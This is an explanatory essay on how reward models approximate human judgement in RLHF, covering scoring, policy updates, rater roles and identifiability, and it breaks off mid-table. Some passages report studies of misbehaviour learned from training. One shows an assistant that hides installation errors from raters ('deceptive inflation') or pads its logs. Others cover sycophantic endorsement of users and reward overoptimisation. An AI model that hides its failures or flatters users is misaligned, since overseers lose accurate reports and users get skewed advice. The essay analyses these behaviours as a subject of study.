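# Reward models as approximations of human judgement: how faithful they must be for reliable policy updates

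## How human judgements become changes in a language model

A reward model is a learned scorer that stands in for people when developers train a language model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Developers fit the reward model to human choices, then use its scores to steer the language model toward responses that people would choose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to each prompt.

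A reward model's scores never match human judgement exactly. Some mismatches seriously harm the trained model, while others seem to do almost no harm. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced and how training uses them.

### Why people do not score the responses themselves

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues argued for a learned reward using Atari games and simulated robots. An agent in such an environment may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person reward it throughout would be "prohibitively expensive". So they showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to score everything else, so people gave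 feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which a reward function seems hard to write by hand.

OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to general-purpose language models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then drew 256,000 responses from the policy in batches of 512, and each response needed a score.

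Those totals are closer together than the usual argument for reward models implies, because at four to nine responses per prompt, the contractors had already looked at between about 130,000 and 300,000 responses. Much of the difficulty in having people score responses during training is timing. Each batch of 512 responses came from a policy that the previous batch had just changed, so people would have had to finish scoring a batch before each of 500 successive updates, then start again for the next training run. With a reward model, people did the labelling once, and the model could then score as many responses as training required. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes against a single reward model.

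### From comparisons to scores

Human judgements are usually collected as comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the longer answer, and the dataset records that preference.

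To turn many such records into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 means people should prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

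The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by a small component that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the person chose response c and rejected response r, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(r))

where the outer r in each term is the scoring function. If the model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly stronger. Pairs that the model gets right by a wide margin contribute hardly anything.

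The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. As Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding 5 to every response's score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that people judge all responses to a prompt on a single scale of quality, and that their mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted the second assumption, because human raters make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. They instead assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. A comparison also leaves out much of the judgement behind it. The PRISM record doesn't show whether the person valued the right name, the caution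 or the length.

### From scores to a policy update

Once the reward model is ready, policy training runs in a loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy then samples again. Researchers call these samples *on-policy* because they come from the model being trained, not from a fixed dataset that other models wrote.

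What the loop tries to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π samples for it, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the policy before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures that movement as the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that were rare under the old one. The coefficient β scales the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, at which a response that has become a hundred times likelier loses about 0.09 points of reward. That penalty is small, but long responses can reach far larger ratios.

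Developers restrain the policy because the reward model is imperfect. Without this restraint, the policy can drift into responses that score well for bad reasons. Past a certain point, further gains in score come with worse responses, which is called overoptimisation.

The size and direction of each change depend on the *advantage*, A(x, y), which is a response's reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. The basic policy-gradient update is

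θ ← θ + η · average of [A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and η for the step size. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response y more likely. The advantage multiplies it. A response with above-average reward gets a push up, a response with below-average reward gets a push down, and the strength of the push grows with the distance from the average.

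Suppose the policy gives four answers to the question about South Africa and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the two middle answers contribute nothing to it. Scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the scores. The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores therefore doesn't affect the update. A reward model could even score every answer to one prompt 5 points too high and every answer to the next 5 points too low without changing the ideal update. But an error that raises one answer's score relative to the others does change the advantages.

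The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average reward and how they keep updates small. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and limits how much each update can change the probability of the policy's responses. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the average of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

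Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the objective above so that developers can fit the policy to human comparisons in one stage. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, with the rewards implicit in the policy's probabilities.

### What reward models do in 2025 and 2026

Some tasks don't require a model of human judgement, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Much recent training relies on such automatic checks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these rule-based checkers with reward models, which can also evaluate role-play, social intelligence and other tasks with no answer key. Many newer reward models are *generative reward models*, which write a critique of the responses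 before giving a verdict.

Besides training policies with reward models, developers use them to select data for fine-tuning and, after training, to rank several candidate responses and deliver the best (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). In these other jobs, the scores sort responses that already exist.

### Letting a stronger model play the human

To check whether a reward model has misdirected a policy's training, people would ideally judge the policy's responses at many points during training and for many versions of the reward model. This would bring back the expense that the reward model was meant to avoid, so researchers often use a substitute for human judges.

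*Gold reward* is the score that the reward model ought to reproduce, and *proxy reward* is the score that it actually gives. In an experiment, the gold reward usually comes from a second, stronger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model. They used it to label the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

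Christiano and colleagues used an early version of this method, in which a program answered some of the comparisons using the game's hidden score. Current versions are larger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, while the policies are 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. The simulated chooser is larger because real human choices may be more complex than anything a language model does, so it should at least be more complex than the models that learn from it.

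Such experiments are good at isolating what happens between the labels and the policy. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, researchers can change one factor, such as the number of comparisons, and measure the effect. Gao and colleagues used this method to find that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tried barely beat chance. Establishing that with human judgements would have taken a great deal of paid labelling.

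Studies that use a gold reward model in place of human labellers provide much weaker evidence about gaps between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. Labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to meet their intent. In an early case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Studies with a gold model cannot detect this kind of failure because they treat the model's judgements as correct by definition.

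Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models may be too similar. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) provides evidence for this, reporting strong biases toward lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. If a gold model and its proxy are both biased toward bold text, a policy that fills its answers with bold text will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement. Gold-model studies probably understate the harm from biases that models share, though it is hard to say by how much.

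*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats an experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge in place of an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The best version of the proposed method still reaches a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary PPO. The result evidently does not depend on one particular gold model, but both judges are language models. Tests with people are rarer than they should be. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, in which fewer than half had been tested on human participants other than their authors. The paper's own method did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, which is mildly reassuring. However, that comparison used control tasks, where the environment supplies a true reward,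 and writing tasks have no such reward.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers to a medical question. One is correct and happens to use bullet points, while the other is wrong and is written as a paragraph. The judge picks the correct answer because bullet points look organised.

The judge has good *outcome fidelity* on this pair because its verdict agrees with the one a careful person would give. Its *process fidelity* is poor because a careful person would have decided based on the medicine. We can't tell the two judges apart from comparison data as long as correct answers tend to have bullet points, and for sorting such answers it may hardly matter which judge we use. Training a policy is riskier because the policy can change its answers. Adding bullet points is far easier than getting the medicine right, and the update reinforces whatever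 raises the score.

A language model can choose the same response as a human expert for different reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked language models to compare responses and list their reasons, then matched those reasons against the ones human experts gave. One prompt asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response as the expert, but cited its appealing emojis and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". The expert had counted the characters and noticed that the other response left out the product's name. The larger model o3 made the same choice and gave three of the expert's four reasons. Across the whole test, even the best models recovered only around 40% of the human reasons.

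These figures need some care because the reasons a judge writes down, even an expert judge, may not be the ones that produced the verdict. A reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons, so researchers have to assess its process fidelity by changing a response and observing how the score changes. Researchers who do this keep finding the same biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still sets out to correct for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

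A reward model cannot match human judgement perfectly, but Ouyang and colleagues' results with InstructGPT suggest that it does not need to. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Training against a reward model of this quality helped to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, Gao and colleagues found that optimising a policy against a proxy reward model improved the policy at first but made it worse when taken too far.

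A single accuracy figure will not settle whether a reward model is good enough, because different uses require different things of it. Picking the best of four finished drafts requires a scorer that can rank those four, while 500 policy updates require scores that stay sound on responses that do not exist yet and that earlier updates will have shaped to score well. How faithful must a reward model be for each use, and when is agreement with human verdicts no longer enough?

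## Deciding which human judgement to approximate

A reward model can only be faithful to the judgement of particular people under particular conditions. A contractor with two minutes, a doctor with an afternoon and a person who has just asked for advice about their own marriage may rank the same two answers differently. The development team decides whose rankings go into the dataset, and every later measure of accuracy depends on that decision. A reward model that scores 90% on new comparisons agrees 90% of the time with the people the team hired, working under the conditions the team gave them.

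### What the raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the first, *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A designer who disagrees with a verdict can overrule it, because the rater was only trying to predict what the designer would say.

Raters can also supply *evidence*. Their verdicts then give the designers reason to believe something new about a matter of fact (whether a dose is safe) or about what a community thinks (whether a word offends people).

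Under *authority*, a verdict counts because of who gave it. The raters act as a small legislature for the wider population, and their decision gives the developer a reason to change the model even if the developer thinks they are wrong. A lone contractor has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample and the developer consents to follow its decision. Coyne argues that raters can hold authority over a company that recruits, pays and instructs them, just as independent agencies supervise the governments that created them. Coyne grants, however, that developers seldom give their consent explicitly.

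The roles call for different practical decisions, which Coyne sets out roughly as follows.

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' verdicts | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or between raters | Majority verdict |
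| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare between raters | Majority verdict, usually |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

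InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They used a shared chat room to answer raters' questions about hard cases, and they tended not to hire candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. These demographics need not matter if the raters only stand in for the researchers, but they would matter a great deal if anyone claimed that the raters spoke for the public.

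If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the 73% agreement among these raters can be used to estimate their error rate. Suppose that every comparison has one answer that the designers would give, that each rater finds it with probability a, and that raters err independently. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.726 gives an a of about 0.84, so each rater would be wrong about 16% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be wrong about 7% of the time, so adding two raters per comparison would remove more than half of the errors.

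Under authority, or where raters are supposed to reveal what a community thinks, the same 27% disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion rather than carelessness. A majority verdict would then discard information, and fitting one score to groups with different tastes causes statistical problems too. The calculation also fails if raters tend to make the same mistakes, which Casper and colleagues consider possible. Three people who all fall for the same confident wrong answer will agree perfectly, so high agreement is weak evidence that raters are right.

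In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, but notes that the team also ran a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which made the raters' judgements less independent. Coyne calls this *self-defeat*, where one part of a procedure undermines another.

Vague instructions cause a related problem. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater can't tell whether to judge "harmless" by company policy, their own standards or the public's. Different raters will interpret the word differently, and the dataset will mix their interpretations. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. That is plausible, but Coyne lists the effect of instructions on raters as a question for future experiments, and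 Casper and colleagues had found no public research on it three years earlier.

A developer can also describe its raters as experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of their answers. This misplaces responsibility, because the raters then seem partly to blame for harm the model causes. Raters can legitimately have more than one role. A jury has authority both because it tends to find the truth and because its members are randomly selected citizens, and a panel of raters could be similar. But a developer that drops raters for disagreeing with it can't also claim that the remaining raters represent the public.

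Coyne recommends assigning different questions to different people. People with medical knowledge would check a dosage, a sample of the community would judge whether song lyrics offend, and the designers could settle the chatbot's tone themselves. A representative panel with real authority would decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, even though the question of who won has a factual answer. Separate procedures cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each resulting score counts. Coyne admits this but replies that a single overall rating already contains such a weighting. That seems right, because a rater who picks the "better" of two answers weighs accuracy against tone privately, and nobody else knows how much each counted.

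Designers still have to choose whose judgement to approximate when a language model replaces the human raters. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses against written principles. The model extends the judgement of whoever wrote those principles, which could be the designers or, as in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group.

### Where a quick verdict departs from a considered one

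A rater reads a prompt and two responses, forms an impression of each, checks whatever is easy to check and chooses one. A considered judgement is what the same person would conclude with enough time, the relevant facts and a chance to reconsider. Developers often pay per comparison, so a rater who stops to verify a claim earns less. Casper and colleagues describe raters who lose attention and others who pass the work to a chatbot. They class both as problems that better procedures can reduce.

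Raters' inability to spot errors is harder to fix. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people evaluated model-written summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Paying them to slow down would not have helped much, since they already had all the time they wanted. In another study from that year, people overlooked security holes that a coding assistant had introduced.

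People who can't check an answer's substance judge it by what they can see. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and this can earn them better ratings. Researchers have also found that human evaluators favour lists and bold text, probably for a similar reason. Length is harder to judge because it sometimes does improve an answer. Coyne notes that "helpfulness" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a rater choosing the more helpful answer must decide alone whether extra length is thoroughness or padding.

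### Raters who like to hear that they are right

Researchers have measured people's liking for agreement more closely. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put 11,587 prompts to 11 models from seven developers and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. (The paper's charts suggest this means percentage points, as people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time on everyday advice questions.) On 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

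Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. About 1,600 imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either endorse or criticise what they had done. Endorsement made people more convinced they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. It also made them 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back.

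To be accurate, a reward model trained on those ratings would have to give a bonus for endorsement. Correcting the bonus would lower the model's measured accuracy, because the people who supplied the test data also liked being endorsed.

It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary training data, because the participants were judging replies about their own behaviour, real or imagined. A contractor who compares two replies to a stranger gains nothing from hearing that the stranger was right, so paid comparisons may favour agreement less. Users who rate their own conversations are much closer to the participants, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was excessively agreeable.

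The experiments also compared only two kinds of reply, endorsement and criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because readers tended to take them as mild endorsement. We therefore can't tell from the results whether even more flattery would keep raising ratings.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either on their own or after talking to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. For a version instructed to flatter, the gap was 59 points, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Despite its slant, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings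 closer together and improved their answers where a correct answer existed.

Both sets of results can be right if people prefer agreement to criticism but dislike excessive agreement. A faithful reward model would then reward agreement up to the amount that raters enjoy and penalise anything beyond it. This would keep a policy from becoming extremely servile, but it would not reduce agreement to the level at which people still apologise when they should, because that level cannot be identified from the ratings.

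The timing of the rating also matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. The flattering group's preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than an AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The difference came mainly from people feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful. A rating at the end of a chat captures those feelings quite well, but it can't capture where the person turns for advice three weeks later.

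### Judging work that the rater only partly sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that even sensible raters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour if they see only part of what it did. In its example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

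Suppose a successful installation is worth 3 points and not trying is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because nobody knows to repair it. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and success produces the same message whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. The rater thinks a silent log has a 25% chance of hiding a failure, so values it at 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75.

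| What the assistant does | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−0.75) = 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.75 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to a rater who sees only the logs. Suppose a rater compares two failed installations, one with a visible error and one with a hidden error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who saw everything would prefer the visible error 73% of the time, while a rater who sees only the logs would prefer the hidden error 78% of the time.

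A reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would score hidden errors above visible ones, so each policy update would make hiding errors more common. Collecting more comparisons would only help the model estimate the wrong scores more precisely, and testing it against more verdicts from the same raters would not reveal the problem.

This can happen even with a careful rater, because a 25% suspicion may be reasonable before training, when the assistant rarely hides anything. With these numbers, the assistant stops gaining from hiding failures only when the rater thinks a silent log is more than two-thirds likely to conceal one. Lang and colleagues derived such a threshold for their own version of the task, and in simulations the trained assistant switched behaviour exactly where they predicted.

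They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. If G is the true value of what the policy did and G_obs is the value the rater infers from what is visible, the rater overestimates by max(0, G_obs − G). A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to raters than the truly best policy does and produces a larger average overestimate. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.9.

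Distrustful raters cause the opposite failure, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing. The assistant then gets a higher rating by printing a long log, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. Their main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In those cases, if standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

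A developer who knew exactly what raters infer from each log could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, and the corrected method found the best action in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. But a successful installation looks the same to a rater whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the rater's choices reflect only an average value for the two cases. Letting raters see more is the more dependable remedy, because no algorithm can recover the separate values from those choices.

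### Whether preferences should be the target at all

Better conditions would bring raters' choices closer to what they prefer on reflection. Some researchers doubt that reward models should copy even reflective preferences.

One argument for approximating people's preferences is that "human values" is a vague term, while people's choices are at least observable. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern also shows that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, they can be represented by one number per outcome, which is what a reward model produces. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, developers of most widely used systems assume that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

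Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that assumption. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and sometimes have no settled way to trade one value against another. When they have none, a forced choice between two responses records a trade-off they never really made. Preferences also change, and people can adapt theirs to addictive or oppressive surroundings without their judgement improving.

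People's stated preferences also depend on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Some of the same users might say, if asked, that the model shouldn't write them. A dataset that records only what users would enjoy doesn't include their views on what the model should do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with the norms that fit a system's role. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard personal choices to that person and may refuse to help harm someone else. Preferences remain useful as data about these norms. They add that RLHF already works this way more than its vocabulary suggests, since raters usually judge whether a response is truthful or follows instructions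 rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

Defenders of preferences can respond that the target could be what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. This would exclude a liking for flattery that they would disown on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they object that some changes in what people value don't come from learning anything, so a developer can't use better information to decide whether the earlier or the later preference should count.

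Someone also has to decide what the norms are, and nobody has much experience of what a good AI assistant owes to the people around it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that decision to society collectively. Until society makes it, developers will mostly write the norms, which invites the elitism and paternalism that Coyne sees as risks of extension. Norms also don't solve the problem of partial observation. A rater who must judge from a silent log whether the assistant was honest is no better placed than one who must judge which log looks better.

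The flattery experiments are fairly strong evidence against copying people's immediate preferences, but weaker evidence against copying their considered ones. After a week, many participants might have been glad of an adviser who told them to apologise. The two targets differ more clearly when a person has thought carefully and still wants something that harms someone else. It is then hard to explain from the user's preferences alone why the assistant should refuse. The dispute hardly matters for choices of tone or format, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow tasks where people readily trade one quality against another.

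Which judgement a reward model approximates depends largely on the question raters answer. In a 2022 project that Coyne describes, DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. Raters can check whether a reply considers it, but if they are asked only about general quality, they may reward the flattery.

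### What to write down before collecting data

For example, a team should settle several things in writing before collecting comparisons for a model that gives advice about personal conflicts, because a stored comparison usually records only which reply was preferred.

- Whose verdict counts, and in what role. If raters are supplying evidence about community standards, the team needs a representative sample and shouldn't drop people for being in the minority. For the model's tone, it can rely on its own taste.
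- The exact question. "Which reply is better?" leaves room for flattery. "Which reply is fairer to both people?" is closer to what an adviser is for.
- Whether users rate their own conversations. They know the facts of the dispute but enjoy being told that they were right. Outsiders have less at stake, but they see only one side of the story.
- What raters can see and do. This includes any sources or tools that the model used, how long raters have, whether they may look things up, and whether anyone asks them again a week later.
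- What happens to disagreement. The team can always work out a majority from individual verdicts later, but it can't recover the individual verdicts from a majority.
- Who may overrule a rater, and on what grounds. Each overruled verdict becomes the designers' judgement, and the dataset should mark it as such.

The team should also set aside a few hundred comparisons for well-qualified raters to judge with complete records and no time limit, although these judgements cost much more. How often the ordinary verdicts differ from them gives a rough estimate of how much error a reward model would still have if it predicted the ordinary verdicts perfectly.

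## What comparisons reveal about the judgement behind them

Even when a team has settled whose judgement it wants and has hired careful, well-informed raters, the reward model learns only from their choices. People can make the same choice for different reasons, and very different populations can produce the same 60–40 split, so even an unlimited supply of honest comparisons leaves parts of the judgement undetermined. The missing information does not always affect policy updates, but some of it determines which response the policy learns to give.

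### The constant that cancels

The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, and the advantage removes it from every update. It doesn't affect which policy is best either. Add a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, and the quantity that training maximises becomes

E[r(x, y)] + E[c(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy chooses responses, not prompts, so it cannot change the middle term, and the same policy is still best. That policy has an explicit formula:

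π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The constant multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by exp(c(x)/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on how developers use the scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the ambiguity each kind of data leaves with the ambiguity each use of the reward can tolerate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where adding a constant to the reward does harm. An agent loses 1 point for every step before it reaches a goal, so it hurries. If 2 points are added to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so it avoids the goal forever. Comparisons between stretches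 of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards. This problem does not affect a language model that gets one score per finished answer, but it can affect an agent that gets a score after every step of a task and can decide how many steps to take.

Comparisons determine the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, their choices don't show how the two groups compare. The reward model will still score both groups, but the gap between their scores will depend on how the model generalises. An error in that gap changes the update, because the policy can produce answers of either length.

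### What a score gap measures

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the better response. The gap is about 1 if 73% prefer it and about 2.9 if 95% do.

Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 73% prefer the answer with the correct drug dose, because the rest can't tell which dose is right. A Bradley-Terry reward model then gives the spelling mistake nearly three times the weight of the dose. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly compares an obvious spelling error with dangerous medical advice. If nearly all raters spot both, Bradley-Terry treats the two corrections as equally important.

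The gap between two responses' reward scores would measure how important the difference is if raters' judgements were equally noisy everywhere. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model in which scores are random, by assuming, among other things, that their spread is fixed. But spelling is easier to judge than drug doses, so a single spread can't be right for both.

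The relative sizes of a reward model's score differences matter most when one response is better on one quality and worse on another. Suppose the model adds 1 for a correct dose and subtracts 2.9 for a spelling mistake. An answer with the correct dose and a spelling mistake then scores 1 − 2.9 = −1.9 relative to a well-spelled answer with the wrong dose, so the policy learns to prefer the wrong dose. Raters might well have chosen differently if they had seen that pair. But a dataset contains few of the combinations that a policy can produce, and the reward model has to infer the rest from the score differences it has learned.

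Perfectly consistent raters would make the gaps in value between outcomes harder to recover. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares only the outcomes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in either case, so their choices don't show whether to gamble. A language model faces a similar decision when it can either hedge or give a bold answer that is sometimes excellent and sometimes wrong.

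A team could estimate p by asking many people about the same pair, but *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* notes that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair. It also reports that Bradley-Terry scores poorly predict raters' direct judgements of preference strength. Asking raters how much better a response is would help, but each label would take more effort, and the same rating may mean different things to different people. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead learns preference strength from response times. This requires no extra effort from raters, but a slow answer may reflect a long text or a distraction instead of a close decision.

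### Three populations behind one percentage

A 50–50 split can mean that everyone is guessing, that two camps firmly disagree, or that nobody sees any difference but everyone must choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. They identify two additions that can: asking the same person twice and letting people decline to choose.

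| Why the split is 50–50 | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their own earlier answer | Raters decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps hold fixed, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and each flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

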